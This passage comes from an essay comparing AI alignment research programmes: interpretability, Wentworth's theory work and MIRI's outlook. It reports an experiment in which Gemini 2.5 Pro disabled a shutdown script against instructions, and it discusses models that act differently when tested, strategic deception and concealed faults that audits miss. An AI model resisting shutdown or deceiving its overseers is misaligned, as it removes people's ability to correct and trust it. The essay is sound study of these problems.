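Soares could point out that a gain in ability made a test useless from one model to the next, while his critics could respond that a method using the model's internals still worked. The 8% figure is uncertain, however. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave, so the result depends on the choice of vector, and a vector can also have side effects unrelated to tests.

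Other results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that methods hold up better when researchers refit them to each model than when they reuse a finding from another model. Smith and colleagues' probe for harmful requests and Lu and colleagues' assistant axis both worked on the models they were fitted to, but a misalignment direction taken from a sibling model backfired. This favours Christiano's stepwise plan over a fixed catalogue of features. The support is limited because the models were all transformers of broadly the same kind and the researchers knew what they were looking for.

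Models that reason at length before answering are a larger change. At the end of 2024 Wentworth worried that findings about ordinary language models would lose their relevance if a system came to work like a society of models talking to each other. Even a correct account of how one model picks its next word might then explain little about what the system does. DeepMind's researchers agree that standard techniques often break on reasoning models, partly because these models choose words with some randomness and researchers can't calculate gradients through those choices.

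But the written reasoning also gave investigators something new to read. In one experiment, researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro mathematics problems and warned it that it would be shut down before it finished them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that allowing the shutdown did, it always complied. They had planned to use more elaborate methods only if simple ones failed, so they didn't need them. This advantage will last only as long as models write down reasoning that reflects how they decide.

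### How fast each programme is moving

In his yearly reports, Wentworth is candid about his slow progress from theory to practice. In *The Plan* (2021), he expected this step to take up most of the work. According to *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), he privately estimated that the whole programme would take eight years, with about three for the core concepts and five for making them work in practice, though he expected the two to overlap.

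After one year he thought he was on schedule. Theory had gone faster than he expected and practice slightly slower, which he noted can be a sign that theory is losing touch with reality. He had hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding natural abstractions in simulated worlds, but did not. An attempt on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, basically failed. A more limited calculation on an image-generating network worked quite well. He gave a 40% chance that safety researchers would converge within a year or two on decoding the internal language of networks, with theorists working out what to translate it into.

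In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months trying to build an image editor. It would let users change natural latents inside an image-generating network, and the pair hoped these would match human concepts better than existing tools did. The editor did not work very well, and Wentworth came to regard it as a major mistake because they learned so little from its failure. Several weeks of work on fluid mechanics had also produced nothing notable by the end of 2024. By then he had largely given up hope that the field would soon settle on shared questions and methods.

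The original estimate, made four years earlier, allowed about three years for the core concepts. At the end of 2025, *The Plan − 2025 Update* described natural latents as arguably the only rigorous foothold on the core problem, and the search for the next one as wide open. The estimate was only a gut feeling, and two people have done most of the work, so the delay is better evidence about this programme at its present size than about theory in general.

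Soares was more pessimistic from the start. In 2022 he guessed that other agent-foundations work MIRI supported would take a century to explain minds well enough to align them if it continued at the previous decade's pace. He thought fifty people might do much better than the three to six then involved. In 2024 MIRI put public communication and policy ahead of technical research because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time.

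The observers also have a deadline. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He was willing to bet strongly that within five to ten years it would work something like a medical scan and find tendencies to deceive or seek power. But he also thought that systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, so the scan might arrive years after the systems that most needed it. He supported limits on chip exports to China partly because a lead of a year or two could give interpretability time to catch up.

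Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei suspected that even a small model contains a billion concepts or more. If he was right, the researchers had found at most about 3% of the model's concepts.

Published tests since then remain well short of the 2027 goal. In AuditBench, tools that read a model's internals did not help on average against well-concealed faults, even planted ones. Steering did repair a real alignment test on Sonnet 4.5, which is more practical progress. But "most model problems" includes problems that nobody has thought to look for, and it is unclear how anyone would count those to tell whether the goal had been met.

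### Proxy tasks or full understanding

Disappointment with slow progress has also divided interpretability researchers. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up complete reverse engineering partly because sparse dictionaries left a persistent error, and because long reasoning and tool use had made models' algorithms much more complicated. Also, when a researcher switches off one part of a network, other parts can compensate, which obscures what the first part did.

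The team now judges its work by *proxy tasks*, measurable problems on present models that stand in for problems with future ones. For example, to prepare for future models that behave differently when tested, researchers can try to stop this behavior in a present model that shows it. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly in the next two to five. It says it would want frequent feedback even if powerful AI were twenty years away.

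This approach can begin inspection without a theory of agency. DeepMind's researchers would welcome a complicated method derived from theory, including singular learning theory, if it beat simple ones on a task that mattered. But they need concepts to choose the task. Their example is a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes that it should lie, which would pass a careless benchmark and miss strategic deception. Wentworth's nail factory illustrates the same problem. Someone has to decide what deception would look like in a stronger system, and a score on the proxy can't show whether they decided correctly.

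Lindsey uses objective tasks mainly to check a finding at the end. He supervised the work on the assistant axis, which began with the vague question of what the assistant character is. The researchers tried things for a month or two without a definite goal. DeepMind's account suggests that choosing a proxy task at the start might not have led to a finding. It also notes that Lindsey's team has early access to new models, where there is more to discover by chance, and doesn't recommend so much freedom to everyone.

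Leo Gao of OpenAI still wants to understand networks completely. In *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, he rejects claims that the programme is dead and argues that knowing the mechanism helps when outside evidence can't easily separate competing explanations. The investigator studying the office assistant faces this problem, because the assistant's polite answers fit two different goals. Gao's evidence includes his team's work on networks whose weights are mostly zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that making models both larger and sparser produced more capable models with simpler circuits, at least for a set of simple tasks that the researchers chose by hand. Gao looks for circuits that are simple and faithful, and he can do this without first defining a goal.

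One reader doubted that complete understanding is possible, because an AI system absorbs more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind, and because fully answering even one question requires arguing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns the answer. The reader still wanted people to pursue the ambitious work because it seemed more likely to carry over to future systems very different from today's. If that is right, researchers who kept only the methods that perform best on current models would be discarding some of their best preparation for later ones.

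Another critic argues that judging research by proxy scores discourages work aimed at understanding. Studying a model's internals takes more effort than using simple behavioural methods, but on a proxy task the two are compared only by results, so researchers tend to drop work that explains something without improving a score. DeepMind's researchers answer that a proxy task can test understanding, for example if people have to find a hidden goal or predict the effect of changing a prompt.

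That answer works for individual projects, but the critic has a point about how researchers choose among methods. Nanda says sparse autoencoders do worse than simpler methods when researchers know which concept they are looking for, but are quite good at suggesting explanations they didn't expect. Tasks with a known concept are much easier to score. If researchers chose mainly such tasks, they would neglect the methods most useful for finding a goal nobody had named.

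### Whether AI systems could do the conceptual work

Both programmes might catch up if AI systems did much of the research. OpenAI proposed a plan to use relatively unaligned AI to help align AI. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, disagreed with the plan but praised the company for publishing it, according to their colleague Rob Bensinger.

Wentworth accepts that researchers will have to hand over some work to AI systems if time is short. *The Plan − 2023 Version* illustrates his doubt about how well this would go with a comedy sketch in which a client orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert can't satisfy the client, and a better expert wouldn't help much, because the client doesn't understand what he is asking for. Wentworth thinks people who asked an AI system for a theory of goals would be in the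 client's position, and would have to tell real progress from plausible nonsense themselves.

To see what his argument requires, suppose an AI system writes 100 theories of goals, one of them right, and reviewers accept 90% of right theories and 10% of wrong ones.

| | Right theories accepted | Wrong theories accepted | Share of accepted theories that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 9.9 | 8% |
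| The system is right twice as often | 1.8 | 9.8 | 16% |
| Reviewers accept half as many wrong theories | 0.9 | 4.95 | 15% |
| The system is right twice as often, and its wrong theories are twice as convincing | 1.8 | 19.6 | 8% |

Improving the system helps about as much as improving the reviewers, so the arithmetic alone doesn't show that human understanding is the bottleneck. Wentworth's case is much stronger if a system that gets better at finding correct theories also gets better at making wrong ones convincing, because the two improvements could then cancel out.

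Reviewers could use a computer to check whether a proof follows from its definitions, but not whether a definition captures what people mean by a goal. Researchers could test a theory's definition by using it to predict how models with unfamiliar planted objectives will behave, and discard the theory if its predictions fail. Experiments on present models could therefore rule out some theories, whichever camp ran them, but a theory that passed could still fail on stronger models.

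The way companies train chatbots makes the reviewers' job harder. Wentworth argues that training on human ratings rewards a model for hiding problems, and he would rather give the research to a model trained only to predict text. A company that asked its AI office assistant for a theory of goals would first need to know whether the assistant was trying to find a correct theory or one its reviewers would rate highly.
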